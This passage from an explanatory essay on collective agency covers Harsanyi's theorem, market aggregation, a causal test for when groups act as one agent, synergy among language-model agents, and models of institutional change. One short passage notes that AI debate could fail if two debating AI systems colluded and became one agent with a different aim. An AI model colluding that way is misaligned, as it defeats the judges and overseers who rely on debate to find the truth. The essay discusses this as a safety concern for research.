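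Another way around Arrow's result is to use more information than rankings contain. Arrow assumed that we cannot meaningfully compare the strength of one person's preferences with another's. If we can, several methods satisfy versions of all his conditions, but they can give different answers. Suppose the cheap model gives one member a welfare of 10 and another a welfare of 2, while the durable model gives each of them 5. A group that maximises total welfare would choose the cheap model, by 12 to 10, while one that maximises the welfare of its worst-off member would choose the durable model, by 5 to 2.

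### Harsanyi's weighted sum

The most influential positive result is a theorem from Harsanyi (1955), *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. It uses *utility functions*, which give each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. An agent who maximises expected utility values a gamble at the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For example, if success is worth 10 to Ada and failure 0, a project with an even chance of succeeding is worth 5 to her.

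The theorem has two assumptions. The first is that the members and the group all maximise expected utility. The second is that the group respects unanimity, at least in the sense that if every member is indifferent between two prospects, so is the group. In the form given by Mongin (1994), it follows that the group's utility function is

u = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b,

where u₁ to uₙ are the members' utility functions, a₁ to aₙ are fixed weights and b is a constant. In other words, the group must maximise a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Harsanyi had in mind a social planner or an impartial moral observer, but the mathematics is the same for a firm.

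The reasoning starts from the assumption that the group is indifferent whenever all its members are. The value it places on a prospect can then depend only on how much utility each member expects from it. Each member values a coin toss between two prospects exactly halfway between the two, and so does the group. The group's utility must therefore change in a straight line as its members' utilities change, which makes it a weighted sum of them plus a constant. The indifference assumption alone allows zero or negative weights. Making all the weights positive requires the stronger assumption that the group prefers one prospect to another whenever some members prefer it and nobody prefers the other.

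Harsanyi's theorem does not contradict Arrow's, because its inputs are utilities, which carry more information than rankings, and its weights set how much one member's gain counts against another's loss. But the theorem does not determine these weights, and no one can derive them from the members' preferences. Multiplying all of Ada's utilities by ten describes the same preferences, so giving Ada and Ben "equal weight" has no meaning until someone decides how to compare their scales. In a firm, the weights might reflect shareholdings or bargaining power.

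Philosophers have mostly argued about whether the theorem supports utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total well-being. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* discusses the objection that the utility numbers may have no connection with well-being, which John Broome calls the "standard objection". Amartya Sen raised a similar doubt about the theorem's relevance. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) answer the objection by assuming that a utilitarian ranking of certain outcomes can be extended to gambles in a way that meets Harsanyi's conditions. The objection matters less for our question, since a group can have goals without promoting anyone's well-being.

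A more relevant limitation is that members may disagree about probabilities. Two men may both want to fight a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning. There may be no single estimate of the odds that would justify the duel for both. A group that followed their unanimous preference would then be acting on beliefs that cannot both be true.

### Alice, Bob and the cake

The AI researcher Richard Ngo objects that weighted sums leave a group too few options. Suppose Alice and Bob each care only about how much cake they get, and twice as much cake is always twice as good. They want to form a group that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities. The group will give all the cake to whoever has the larger weight. If the weights are equal, the group is indifferent to how the cake is divided, so the smallest incentive could lead it to give everything to either of them.

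Alice and Bob might prefer to toss a coin for the cake, which seems fair. But an agent that maximises expected utility never strictly prefers a coin toss to both possible results, so the group could not value the toss for its fairness. Whoever lost would also have a reason to break the agreement. Ngo thinks the underlying problem is that once Alice and Bob merge into a single maximiser, nothing in it separately protects each one's interests.

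One commenter replied that this underestimates how strange Alice and Bob's preferences are. People whose utility is proportional to cake don't mind getting nothing half the time if they get more than twice as much the other half. Suppose a day's budget buys 12 cakes for whichever of them is cheaper to supply that day, or 8 for the other, and each is the cheaper one half the time. Splitting the budget equally would give each of them 6 cakes on the days they are cheaper to supply and 4 on the other days, an average of 5. Giving everything to the cheaper one yields an average of 6 each. Both would choose this arrangement in advance, and it also maximizes the equally weighted sum of their utilities. If extra cake becomes less valuable the more someone has, maximizing a weighted sum will usually divide the cake between them. With logarithmic utilities and weights of 0.6 and 0.4, for instance,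 Alice gets six cakes out of ten and Bob gets four.

The forum post *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* goes further and argues against adding a separate term for equality to the sum. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal for what a powerful AI should aim at.) According to the post, our intuitions about fair shares concern goods such as cake and are a poor guide to distributing utility.

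I think the reply refutes the claim that weighted sums are absurd in themselves. Ngo accepted the commenter's points but answered that the solution depends on idealised bargaining. In practice, Alice and Bob usually have to ask each other what they want, and either can gain by exaggerating. They would also have to trust the merged agent to keep to the agreed weights once one of them starts to lose. Letting one person cut a cake and the other choose a piece avoids both problems, because it gives each person some control and does not rely on honesty. Ngo's alternative to Harsanyi's picture, coalitional agency, starts from such procedures.

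### Markets and the representative consumer

Economists face the same question when they ask whether a population of consumers behaves like one large consumer. Suppose Alice and Bob now each have €12 to spend on bread and cheese. Alice wants six cheeses first and spends the rest on bread. Bob wants six loaves first and spends the rest on cheese.

| Prices | Alice buys | Bob buys | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
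| Bread €1, cheese €2 | 6 cheeses | 6 loaves, 3 cheeses | 6 loaves, 9 cheeses |
| Bread €2, cheese €1 | 3 loaves, 6 cheeses | 6 loaves | 9 loaves, 6 cheeses |

Both shoppers behave sensibly, but together they buy more bread when bread is more expensive. At the first set of prices, they spend €24 on six loaves and nine cheeses, although nine loaves and six cheeses would have cost only €21. A single shopper who did this would evidently prefer the basket with more cheese. At the second set of prices, the pair spends €24 on the basket with more bread, although the other would have cost only €21. No single consumer who has stable preferences and always likes having more would do both.

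Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed in the early 1970s how far this problem extends. Their theorem concerns excess demand, the amount of each good that people want to buy minus the amount available, at every possible set of prices. If all consumers are rational, total excess demand has no jumps as prices change, depends only on relative prices, and has a total value of zero because people spend what they earn. Sonnenschein, Mantel and Debreu proved that rationality guarantees essentially nothing else. For any pattern with these properties, some population of rational consumers would produce it, as long as prices stay away from zero and there are at least as many consumers as goods. So even if everyone in a market is rational, there may be several sets of prices at which supply equals demand, and prices may not settle at any of them.

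The theorem lets the economist invent whatever population will produce the pattern. Actual markets can still be predictable, because information about real people's incomes and tastes can rule out many patterns. The theorem shows that predictions need such information, because assuming that individuals are rational is not enough.

In 1953, William Gorman found the condition under which a population behaves like one consumer. At any given prices, everyone, rich or poor, must divide an extra euro among goods in the same way. Total demand then depends only on prices and total income, so moving money from one person to another doesn't change it. Alice and Bob don't meet this condition, because at the first set of prices Alice would spend an extra €2 on two loaves, while Bob would spend it on one cheese. Real populations generally don't meet it either, since poor households tend to spend more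 of any extra income on food than rich ones do.

Economists nevertheless often model an entire economy as a single "representative" individual. Alan Kirman criticised this practice in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* (1992). Kirman argued that even if this individual's choices match the economy's totals today, they may not match after a policy change, because real people will react to the change in different ways. The representative may also prefer one policy to another when every actual person prefers the opposite. In that case, anyone who treated the representative's preferences as the society's goals would recommend the policy that everyone likes less.

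### What the procedure adds

Alice and Bob's shopping is incoherent because they decide independently. They could make it coherent by pooling their €24 and putting one of them in charge, or by agreeing on weights for their utilities and buying whatever maximises the weighted sum. Either arrangement would give the pair consistent preferences over baskets, but those preferences would depend on the arrangement as well as on what Alice and Bob want.

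The same is true of the directors and the judges. Two firms could have boards with identical opinions and pursue different products because their chairs call the votes in a different order. A firm could change its goals without any director changing theirs, by moving from votes on premises to votes on conclusions. We can therefore compute a group's goals from its members' goals only if we also know its procedure. List and Pettit think this dependence helps to show that a group can be an agent in its own right, although, as Roth argued, showing that it has a group mind takes further steps.

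A board's written procedure may not be enough to predict what the board will pursue. Members who know the rules can misreport their views, as a director might to save a factory, and a chair may have more influence than the company's charter suggests. We also need to know how the board reaches its decisions in practice, including who frames the questions and what members gain by answering honestly.

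## How can behaviour show that a group acts as a single agent?

Outsiders such as retailers and regulators rarely know how a firm's board reaches its decisions. They see only what the firm does, and how that changes when costs, taxes or competitors change. Dennett's intentional stance can work with such evidence, but it does not specify how good its predictions must be or what range of circumstances they must cover. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) turns the idea into a mathematical test. The test compares a detailed model of the members with a simpler model in which the group makes one decision, and checks whether the two still agree after someone changes the circumstances.

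### Two models of one group

Suppose the washing-machine firm has a motor department and a casing department, and each must choose between an old and a new standard for fittings. Each department gets a payoff of 2 if both choose the new standard, 1 if both choose the old one, and 0 if they choose different standards, because their parts won't fit together.

Jørgensen and colleagues model this situation in detail as a *causal game*. A causal model lists variables and describes how each depends on the others, so that we can work out what would happen if we intervened on one of them. In a causal game, some of the variables are decisions, and each decision-maker has a utility function. The version used here represents each department's strategy (its rule for choosing) separately from the choice itself. An agent's strategy depends on its circumstances, so a department that cares about the payoffs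 would change its strategy if they were reversed. The paper's main standard of rationality is *best response*, which requires each strategy to maximise expected utility given everything else, including the other department's strategy. When all the strategies are best responses to one another, they form a Nash equilibrium, and these equilibria are the model's predictions.

In the simpler model the firm chooses both fittings at once. Two translations connect the models. One, written τ, turns the departments' choices into a choice by the firm. The other, ω, turns an intervention on the departments' circumstances into an intervention on the firm's. The simpler model is a *causal abstraction* of the detailed one if, for every intervention y that the translation covers,

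τ(result of y in the detailed model) = result of ω(y) in the simpler model.

If the results are uncertain, their probabilities must be the same on both sides. The departments form a collective agent if the simpler model passes this check and the firm's strategy in that model is always a rational response to some utility function.

The two departments fail the test even though they want the same thing. If both use the old standard, neither can gain by switching alone. The detailed model therefore has two equilibria, one for each standard, whereas a single decision-maker would always choose the new one. The departments would pass if each assumed that the other would adapt to its choice, because each would then choose the new standard. Whether members with a common goal act as one agent can therefore depend on how they reason about one another.

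### A learner with two parts

A group can also pass the test when no member wants what the group pursues. The paper's main example is an *actor-critic* learner, a common kind of machine-learning system with two parts. The critic aims only to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring. The actor aims only to pick actions for which the critic predicts high reward. Similarly, a firm could pursue revenue by paying its forecasting office for accurate revenue forecasts and its planning office for choosing plans with high forecasts, without paying either office for revenue itself.

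Suppose the learner has two actions. The first leads to a good state with probability 0.3 and the second with probability 0.8, and otherwise each leads to a bad state. The good state brings a reward with probability 0.9 and the bad state with probability 0.2. An accurate critic gives the first action a score of 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41 and the second a score of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76, so the actor takes the second. Swapping the two states' reward probabilities changes the scores to 0.69 and 0.34, and the actor switches to the first action. A single agent that cared directly about reward would have made the same choices. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds whatever the probabilities are.

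The result solves a puzzle about incentives. When researchers use a causal diagram to identify the incentives of the actor and the critic separately, neither appears to have an incentive to influence the state of the world. Yet the system as a whole seems to have one, since it gets more reward in some states than in others. Kenton and colleagues proposed drawing the system as a single agent in 2023, but did not explain what justified this. It is justified because the single-agent model makes the same predictions under intervention, and the incentive appears in that model.

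The proof covers interventions on the action, the states and the rewards, but not on the critic. If someone tampers with the critic so that it overrates the first action, the actor will favour that action too. The single-agent model cannot represent this because it contains no critic. Similarly, the firm would look like a single agent seeking revenue until someone falsified the forecasts. Anyone who claims that a group acts as one agent should therefore specify the changes under which the claim should hold.

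### Constant goals and fixed rules

The test is far too easy to pass if the utility function can give every outcome the same number. All options are then equally good, so whatever a thing does is a best response. A stone, a crowd or the wheat market would count as a rational agent that is indifferent to everything. Like the attribution Dennett considered for the lectern, this one makes no false predictions but no informative ones either.

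Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a *non-trivial* agent as one that follows different strategies in at least two sets of circumstances. This excludes the stone but still allows some empty attributions. For example, a committee that changed its policy with the phases of the moon would count as non-trivial, even though a constant utility function would fit its behaviour perfectly. To be informative, a goal attribution also needs a utility function that some possible behaviour would contradict.

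Proposition 16 in the paper shows that a group whose members all have fixed strategies is not a non-trivial agent, which avoids having to try every possible goal. A vending machine, for example, responds to coins, but its rule for responding stays the same if sugar becomes expensive or the building's tenants leave. Such a machine is not a non-trivial agent and, according to the proposition, neither is a set of them. The proposition assumes that every set of circumstances in the simpler model corresponds to some intervention in the detailed model. The members follow the same rules under all of these interventions, so they respond to the same inputs in the same way. Since the two models agree, the group must do so too.

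The argument also requires the simpler model to keep all the information the members act on. If a shop's staff always sell umbrellas when it rains and shovels when it snows, a model that records only "bad weather" will show the shop switching from umbrellas to shovels in a cold winter, as if the staff had changed their strategy. An ant colony may be a similar case. If every ant has fixed rules for laying and following scent trails, the colony cannot be a non-trivial collective agent in a model that records all the trails. But the proposition does not apply to a model that records only where the food is and where the colony forages, and in that model the colony does adapt when the food moves. So whether the colony counts as an agent can depend on how much detail the model includes.

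### Countries that pollute

Jørgensen and colleagues also applied the test to imaginary countries that choose how much to pollute. Treated as an agent, country c has the utility function

U = A·q − B·q² − D·Q²,

where q is the country's own pollution and Q is the world total. A represents the benefit of polluting activities, B makes each further unit less beneficial, and D represents the harm from the world's pollution. The country does best when A − 2Bq − 2DQ = 0, which means that

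q = A/(2B) − (D/B)·Q.

Adding this up over all countries gives the total in equilibrium:

Q = ½ · (sum of all A/B) ÷ (1 + sum of all D/B).

Suppose two countries have A/B ratios of 10 and 6, and each has a D/B ratio of 0.5. Together they emit ½ × 16 ÷ 2 = 4 units. The first country emits 5 − 0.5 × 4 = 3 units and the second emits 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1. Now suppose a tax in the first country lowers its A/B ratio to 6.

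| | First country | Second country | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tax | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| After the tax | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

The second country pollutes more, although nobody taxed or subsidised it, because an extra unit of pollution does less harm when the total is lower. A forecaster who assumed that its emissions would stay at 1 would predict a total of about 2.67, which is too low. Treating a country as an agent helps with this kind of prediction because it concerns how one country will respond to a change in another.

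Whether real voters would make a country behave like this depends on how they vote. The simulation had five countries with 1,000 citizens in all, between 99 and 412 in each. Every citizen had a utility function of the form above, with randomly drawn values. The interventions reduced citizens' benefit from pollution by varying amounts, as taxes or advocacy might, and each country then set its pollution by one of three rules:

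- Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) voting: citizens report their utility functions, side payments make it in their interest to report honestly, and the country chooses the level with the highest total utility.
- Median voting: the country adopts the median of the levels that its citizens favour.
- Random dictator: one citizen, drawn at random, decides.

The researchers trained a neural network to convert the changes in citizens' preferences into a new A/B ratio for each country. They used 1,000 sets of interventions for training and 500 others for testing. They compared the network's errors with those of a baseline that always predicted that pollution would stay at its pre-intervention levels.

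| Voting rule | Error when countries are modelled as agents | Baseline error | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

(The errors are average absolute differences from the true pollution levels, added up over the five countries.)

The VCG result is mainly a check on the method. If all citizens have utility functions of this form, so does their sum, and a VCG country is exactly an agent that maximises its citizens' total utility, as in Harsanyi's theorem with equal weights. The remaining error therefore comes from the estimation. The median result is more informative because the single-agent model was not guaranteed to fit. The median citizen has preferences of the right form, but an intervention can change which citizen is the median. The model still removed almost nine tenths of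 the baseline error.

The random dictator rule fails because the same intervention leads to different pollution levels depending on who is drawn. The model assigns each country one goal for each intervention, so its single prediction cannot match results that vary with the draw. Even the baseline's error is nearly four times as large under this rule as under the others. The network did slightly worse than the baseline, probably because it fitted some of the random variation in its training data as if the interventions had caused it. Once the dictator is known, the country behaves exactly like an agent with that citizen's utility function, but its goal can change from one draw to the next.

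The researchers present the simulation as a proof of concept, and some of its assumptions favour the single-agent model. The citizens' utility functions have the same form as the countries', and the population never changes. The good result for median voting therefore does not show that a country's goal would persist if its citizens were replaced.

### Intent in a single choice

A much simpler test is whether a group's choice could be the best way of achieving any goal. Kulveit's forum post *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), about agents composed of other agents, recommended asking whether it makes sense to model a collective as an agent. The test comes from a reviewer of the post, who offered a toy model of what this could mean.

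In the toy model, a decision and the state of the world together determine how likely each outcome is. A decision shows intent if some beliefs and utility function would make it strictly better than every alternative. For a group, we combine the members' decisions into one and treat everybody else's decisions as part of the world. The group has "collective intent" if its combined decision passes the same test.

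For example, suppose two players can each choose heads, choose tails or flip a fair coin, and both flip. Each player's decision can show intent. The first player might want the two results to match but believe that the second will somehow choose the opposite of any definite choice. Flipping then gives an even chance of a match, which is better than none. But the pair's combined decision shows no collective intent. It makes four results equally likely, so its expected utility is the average of their utilities, and the pair could do at least as well by choosing the best result directly. If both players had chosen heads, they would have shown collective intent, because that is the best decision for a pair that wants two heads.

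Requiring a decision to be strictly best excludes constant utility functions, which make all decisions equally good. But the model still counts too much as collective intent, including two strangers who both happen to choose heads. The test of Jørgensen and colleagues is stricter, because a group must keep responding rationally to the same utility function when circumstances change. If there were a prize for choosing one head and one tail, a pair acting as one agent would win it every time, but two strangers who can't coordinate could easily miss it. The reviewer called the toy model extremely simplistic and thought that a full version would first need a better theory of single agents.

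### Information that no member has alone

Another approach is to look for patterns in the whole group that do not appear in any one member's behaviour. *Synergy* is information that several variables provide about something only when taken together. Suppose two people each toss a coin and win a prize if the results differ. Seeing one coin leaves the chance of a win at one half, so we need to see both to know whether they won.

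Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looked for synergy in groups of AI systems playing a guessing game. Each agent proposes a whole number, and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents never see one another's guesses and do not know the group's size. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. The game is hard for agents that all think alike. If ten agents all guess the same number in each round, their total is always a multiple of ten, so they can never reach a target of 63. They also tend to overshoot, because they all lower or raise their guesses together. Human groups can solve the game by settling into different roles, in which some people change their guesses a lot in response to the feedback and others hardly change theirs.

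One of the measures compares how well the group's present error predicts its next error with how well the individual guesses do:

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − sum over members of I(Xₜ; Vₜ₊₁).

V is the difference between the group's total and the target, X is one member's guess relative to an equal share of the target, and I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A positive score means that the whole provides more information about its own future than the sum of what its parts provide individually. The score can miss synergy in groups whose members behave alike, because it subtracts their shared information once for every member. Riedl therefore also measured synergy between pairs of agents directly and calculated how well groups of three predicted the next error.

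The main experiment consisted of 600 games, each played by ten copies of GPT-4.1, a language model that OpenAI released in 2025. A third of the groups received only the rules. In another third, each agent also received a persona with an occupation, personality traits and values. The remaining groups received personas and an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

Both synergy measures were above chance in all three conditions. But for the formula above, only about 3.5 per cent of individual games were statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, so the evidence comes from pooling many games and does not identify particular groups as synergistic. The conditions differed more clearly in other ways. Agents with personas were more likely to keep to distinct roles, and agents also told to think about the others were more likely still. The guesses of three agents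 together reliably predicted the group's next error only in groups given that last instruction. Even there, three agents' guesses predicted it no better than those of the best two, which suggests that the coordination was mostly alignment between pairs of agents.

The three conditions had similar success rates. Across games, neither synergy nor redundancy (overlap in the information that agents provide) predicted success alone, but groups with more of both did better. Three other models, Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3, showed similar signs of synergy, but the smaller Llama 3.1 8B mostly failed to stop overshooting.

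Synergy is a weaker basis for attributing goals than the causal test. Riedl notes that it is a structural property that also occurs in very simple systems and does not imply sophisticated thought. For example, the two coins that decide the prize have perfect synergy but no goals. A group can also pursue a goal with hardly any synergy. If everyone in a firm carries out the owner's plan, we may be able to predict almost everything the firm will do from the owner's intentions. Measuring synergy can show that members' contributions complement one another, but we need something like an intervention on payoffs to find out what goal they serve.

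### What behaviour leaves out

A group can pass the causal test even if its members don't know they belong to a group, don't accept its plans and can't make promises in its name. Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge that philosophers usually require more, and do not claim to capture everything agency involves. They defend the narrower definition as a starting point that works the same way at every level, from the parts of a learning algorithm to countries. It also suits their practical concern that several simple AI systems might together form an agent with goals and abilities that none of them has. Someone who wants to prevent this needs to know what the group would do if its circumstances changed, whether or not it has anything like a shared intention.

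They give the example of AI debate, a proposed safety method in which two AI systems argue against each other so that a judge can find the truth more easily. The method could fail if the debaters colluded and in effect became one agent with a different aim. A theorem like Proposition 16 could in principle rule this out. But the proposition as it stands would help only if the debaters' strategies never responded to changes in the rules or rewards, and AI systems usually learn their strategies by responding to rewards.

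Some researchers think we should look at how a system works inside. The preprint *A quantifiable information-processing hierarchy provides a necessary condition for detecting agency* ranks systems by how far their way of processing inputs changes over time. Systems that react without memory rank lowest, below systems whose internal states let the past affect the present. A defender of behavioural tests can reply that memory matters for prediction only if it eventually affects what the system does, and that a long enough series of interventions would reveal the effect. This reply is convincing in principle, but less so for an observer who sees a group only a few times and might learn more from its records and procedures.

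Even when a group clearly has a goal, its behaviour may also not show which one, because different goals can lead to the same actions. A firm that cuts prices to increase its profits and one that cuts them to drive out a competitor may behave identically until the competitor leaves. Only the second firm has achieved its aim at that point, and we may have to wait for such an event to tell the two apart.

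Behaviour alone also doesn't show whether a goal belongs to the group or to one powerful person in it. A country with a permanent dictator, for example, would easily pass the test. To tell which, we would have to replace the person in charge and see whether the group still pursues the goal.

Researchers can easily make interventions of this kind in a simulation, but such interventions are rare in history. Nobody can impose a thousand different sets of taxes on the same country, and a firm seldom replaces its chief executive for reasons unrelated to its performance. A sudden death or an unexpected change in the law can serve as a substitute, but each firm or state experiences only a few such events. Behavioural evidence about real institutions will therefore usually be much weaker than evidence about groups of AI systems, which researchers can run repeatedly under different conditions.

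## How do institutions and their members shape one another?

Replacing a firm's chief executive can show whether a goal belongs to the firm or to one person, but only if the successor did not learn the goal from the firm. A successor who has worked there for twenty years may have come to want whatever the firm rewards. Members also influence the firm, as when newcomers bring values that eventually change its rules. Social scientists have described this two-way influence in diagrams, general theories of society and equations.

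### Coleman's diagram and Giddens's structuration

Suppose the washing-machine firm promotes engineers who deliver their designs on time. An engineer finds a fault in a motor but doesn't report it, because that would delay the launch by a month. Colleagues also keep quiet about the faults they find, and the firm sells unreliable machines.

The sociologist James Coleman drew explanations of this kind as a diagram with four corners, often known as Coleman's boat. Ylikoski (2021), in *Understanding the Coleman boat*, traces it to a paper of 1986. Applied to the firm, its corners are:

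1. Social conditions: the firm promotes people who deliver on time.
2. Individual situation: the engineer expects to lose a promotion by reporting the fault.
3. Individual action: the engineer keeps quiet.
4. Social outcome: the firm's machines are unreliable.

*Coleman's Diagram* (Raub, 2023) names three links between social conditions, individual actions and collective outcomes. Bridge assumptions link social conditions to a person's situation, a theory of action links that situation to what the person does, and transformation rules link many people's actions to the outcome. The transformation rules matter as much here as they did for voting. If nine out of ten engineers stay silent about a problem, the tenth engineer's single report will still stop a launch if managers act on one report, but not if they act only on repeated complaints.

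Coleman illustrated the idea with a simulation game. *Causal pathways through Coleman's boat* (2012) explains that the roles in such a game give players their interests, and the rules determine what each player may do and how those actions affect the others. *Microfoundations and meso causation* (2012) criticises Coleman for excluding explanations that link one organisation's conduct directly to another's without mentioning individuals, as when we say that a new safety law led a firm to recall its machines. It accepts that every organisation works through individuals but denies that every explanation has to mention them.

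We have to go through the diagram more than once to represent influence in both directions. Complaints about the unreliable machines lead the managers to introduce a bonus for quality, which changes the conditions the engineers face. The diagram doesn't specify what happens at each step, and *Explanation in Sociology and Coleman’s Diagram* (2026) warns against mistaking it for a theory.

Anthony Giddens's theory of *structuration* holds that structure is "both the medium and the outcome" of the activities it organises, so structure and action are not separate things that take turns (Giddens 1984, *The Constitution of Society*, reproduced in Generation Online's *The concept of structure*). He wanted to overcome the division between approaches that start from society as a system and those that start from people's own understanding of what they do. The firm, for example, has an unwritten rule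 that engineers should not report faults before a launch. An engineer relies on this rule in deciding to keep quiet, and by keeping quiet shows new colleagues that it holds. Giddens also insisted that structure enables people as well as constraining them. Knowing the unwritten rules is part of what enables the engineer to work with colleagues at all.

According to a summary from the University of Missouri–St. Louis, the sociologist Margaret Archer objected that we have to treat structure and action as independent to analyse how they affect each other. The firm's promotion policy, for example, existed before its present engineers arrived, and any change they make to it will apply in the future. Coleman's diagram keeps this order of events, which makes it the better starting point for a model of change. But the diagram makes it easy to overlook Giddens's point that an unwritten rule lasts only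 as long as people keep acting on it.

### Institutions as equilibria

Game theory helps explain why institutional practices persist. If everyone else keeps quiet about faults, an engineer who reports one gets blamed for the delay. But if everyone else reports them, hiding one makes an engineer stand out when the machine breaks. Either practice can therefore be a Nash equilibrium, which scholars of institutions describe as *self-enforcing*.

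This explains why a practice is stable, but it also seems to imply that change can only come from outside, since nobody has a reason to depart from the practice. Greif and Laitin (2004), in *A Theory of Endogenous Institutional Change*, explain how an institution, a term they use broadly enough to include shared norms and beliefs, can also contribute to its own change. An institution depends on conditions such as people's wealth, skills and loyalties. These conditions, which Greif and Laitin call *quasi-parameters*, are fixed in the short run, but the institution itself may alter them over the years. An institution is self-reinforcing if it alters them so that it could survive in a wider range of circumstances, and self-undermining if the changes narrow that range.

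They represent this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each gains in the short run by defecting. Suppose cooperation pays each player b per round, mutual defection pays nothing, and cheating a cooperator pays b + e once, after which cooperation is over for good. Let δ be the value of a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. If the players expect b to stay as it is, cooperating is worthwhile when

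b/(1 − δ) ≥ b + e, which means that δ ≥ e/(b + e).

With b and e both equal to 2, cooperation requires a δ of at least 0.5. In Greif and Laitin's version, each round of cooperation changes b a little. If b grows to 6, a δ of 0.25 is enough, so even much less patient players would cooperate. If b shrinks, two players with a δ of 0.6 will keep cooperating until b drops below about 1.33, and then stop. An observer would see a sudden breakdown and might blame a recent event. This account assumes that the players don't foresee the decline. If they did, neither would cooperate in the last worthwhile round, so neither would have a reason to cooperate in the round before it, and cooperation would never begin.

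Greif and Laitin think that people usually miss such changes because they have limited attention and know little about the conditions that support an institution, and that even people who notice an old practice is failing find it hard to agree on a new one.

Their main historical example compares two medieval cities. Genoa's leading clans kept the peace because each feared the other's strength. Peace brought trade, which made the city a richer prize, so the clans fortified their quarters, built up networks of clients and taught their members to avenge insults. From 1154 a threat from the Holy Roman Emperor kept them united. When wars in Germany distracted him in 1164, Genoa fell into civil war, although it had been peaceful without any imperial threat ten years earlier. In 1194 the clans agreed to hire an outsider, the *podestà*, to govern for a year with his own soldiers. He received his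 high wage at the end of a successful term and could not count on it if one clan seized power, so he had good reason to side with whichever clan was attacked. This restored order for a time, but the clans kept arming and the system eventually collapsed.

In Venice, each clan expected the others to unite against any clan that tried to take over. The city chose its leader, the doge, by a procedure that began with a committee of thirty drawn by lot and went through nine more steps of lottery and delegation. It also spread offices and profits widely. Clans therefore had little to gain from private strength, so they invested less in it and threatened the arrangement less over time.

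### When values and institutions change together

Genoa's clans changed what their members valued as well as what they could afford. Bisin and Verdier (2024), in *On the Joint Evolution of Culture and Political Institutions*, give values their own equation. Their society consists of elites and ordinary citizens, and its government chooses the policy that maximises a weighted sum of the two groups' welfare. The form is the same as in Harsanyi's theorem, but here the weights represent political power, and they are what Bisin and Verdier mean by institutions. Because the government cannot bind itself in advance, it may for example tax workers so heavily that they work less. Power then shifts towards whichever group has the stronger interest in avoiding such damage. Meanwhile, a cultural trait spreads according to

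change in q = q(1 − q) × S,

where q is the share of people in one of the groups who have the trait and S is the trait's advantage under present conditions. The advantage may arise because people imitate those who do well, or because parents work harder to pass on values that they expect to benefit their children. Change is slowest when almost everyone or almost no one has the trait.

Changes in values and institutions can amplify each other. In one of the paper's examples, the elite consists of aristocrats, who live off taxes on workers, and a bourgeoisie that values work. When workers gain power, taxes fall and aristocrats have less reason to pass on their habits. The bourgeoisie grows, which makes the elite more willing to give workers further power. In another example, the changes dampen each other. Citizens with a civic culture monitor corrupt officials, and this culture spreads more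 easily when citizens have power. But as more citizens monitor officials, there is less need to give citizens formal power.

Bisin and Verdier use a *cultural multiplier* to measure how much changes in people's values add to or subtract from a reform's effect. Suppose a reform would shift political power by 10 points if nobody's values changed, but shifts it by 15 once values change. The multiplier is 15/10 − 1 = 0.5. If the final shift is 6 points, the multiplier is 6/10 − 1 = −0.4.

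### A toy model of reform from above

A much simpler model, invented here purely as an illustration, shows why the starting point matters. Let q be the share of people with a civic trait, such as a readiness to report wrongdoing, and let s be the quality of an institution, from 0 to 1. In each period they change to

q′ = q + q(1 − q) × 0.4(s − 0.5)

s′ = s + 0.5(q − s).

The trait spreads when the institution's quality is above one half and declines when it is below. The institution's quality moves halfway towards the share of people with the trait.

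| Period | Imposed reform: q | Imposed reform: s | Damaged institution: q | Damaged institution: s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| 20 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

In the first case, a reformer has given a good institution to a population in which few people have the trait. The trait spreads at first, but the institution decays faster than people change, and soon both decline. Someone evaluating the reform after one period would have judged it a success. In the second case, the institution is bad but most people have the trait. The share of people with the trait falls slightly at first, but the institution recovers, and then both improve.

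The reform fails even if it starts with a perfect institution (s = 1), because the share rises only from 0.30 to about 0.36 before it declines. Sustained support works better, though five periods are too few. If someone keeps the institution's quality at 0.7 for ten periods, the share reaches 0.49 and continues to rise after the support ends, while the quality slips to about 0.53 and then recovers.

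These results depend on how fast the institution adjusts. If its quality moved only 2 per cent of the way towards q in each period, the original reform would succeed without help, because the institution would stay good long enough for the trait to spread to more than half the population. Reforms from above can therefore succeed in the model, which suggests that the success of a new court or electoral system may depend on whether it can withstand hostile or indifferent users until their habits change.

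Bisin and Verdier's model has a similar boundary between societies that become democratic and societies that return to rule by extraction. They imagine an outside push towards democracy in three countries. One would have become democratic anyway, one remains autocratic despite the push, and the third, which is near the boundary, becomes democratic because of it. The average effect of the push would therefore be a poor guide to its effect in any one country.

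### Sudden changes in culture

In the toy model, the share of people with the trait can never change by more than five percentage points in a period. In *Culture, Institutions, and Social Equilibria*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2025) argue that models of this kind wrongly exclude sudden change. They point out that American attitudes to gay marriage were transformed within a decade, much faster than one generation replaces another.

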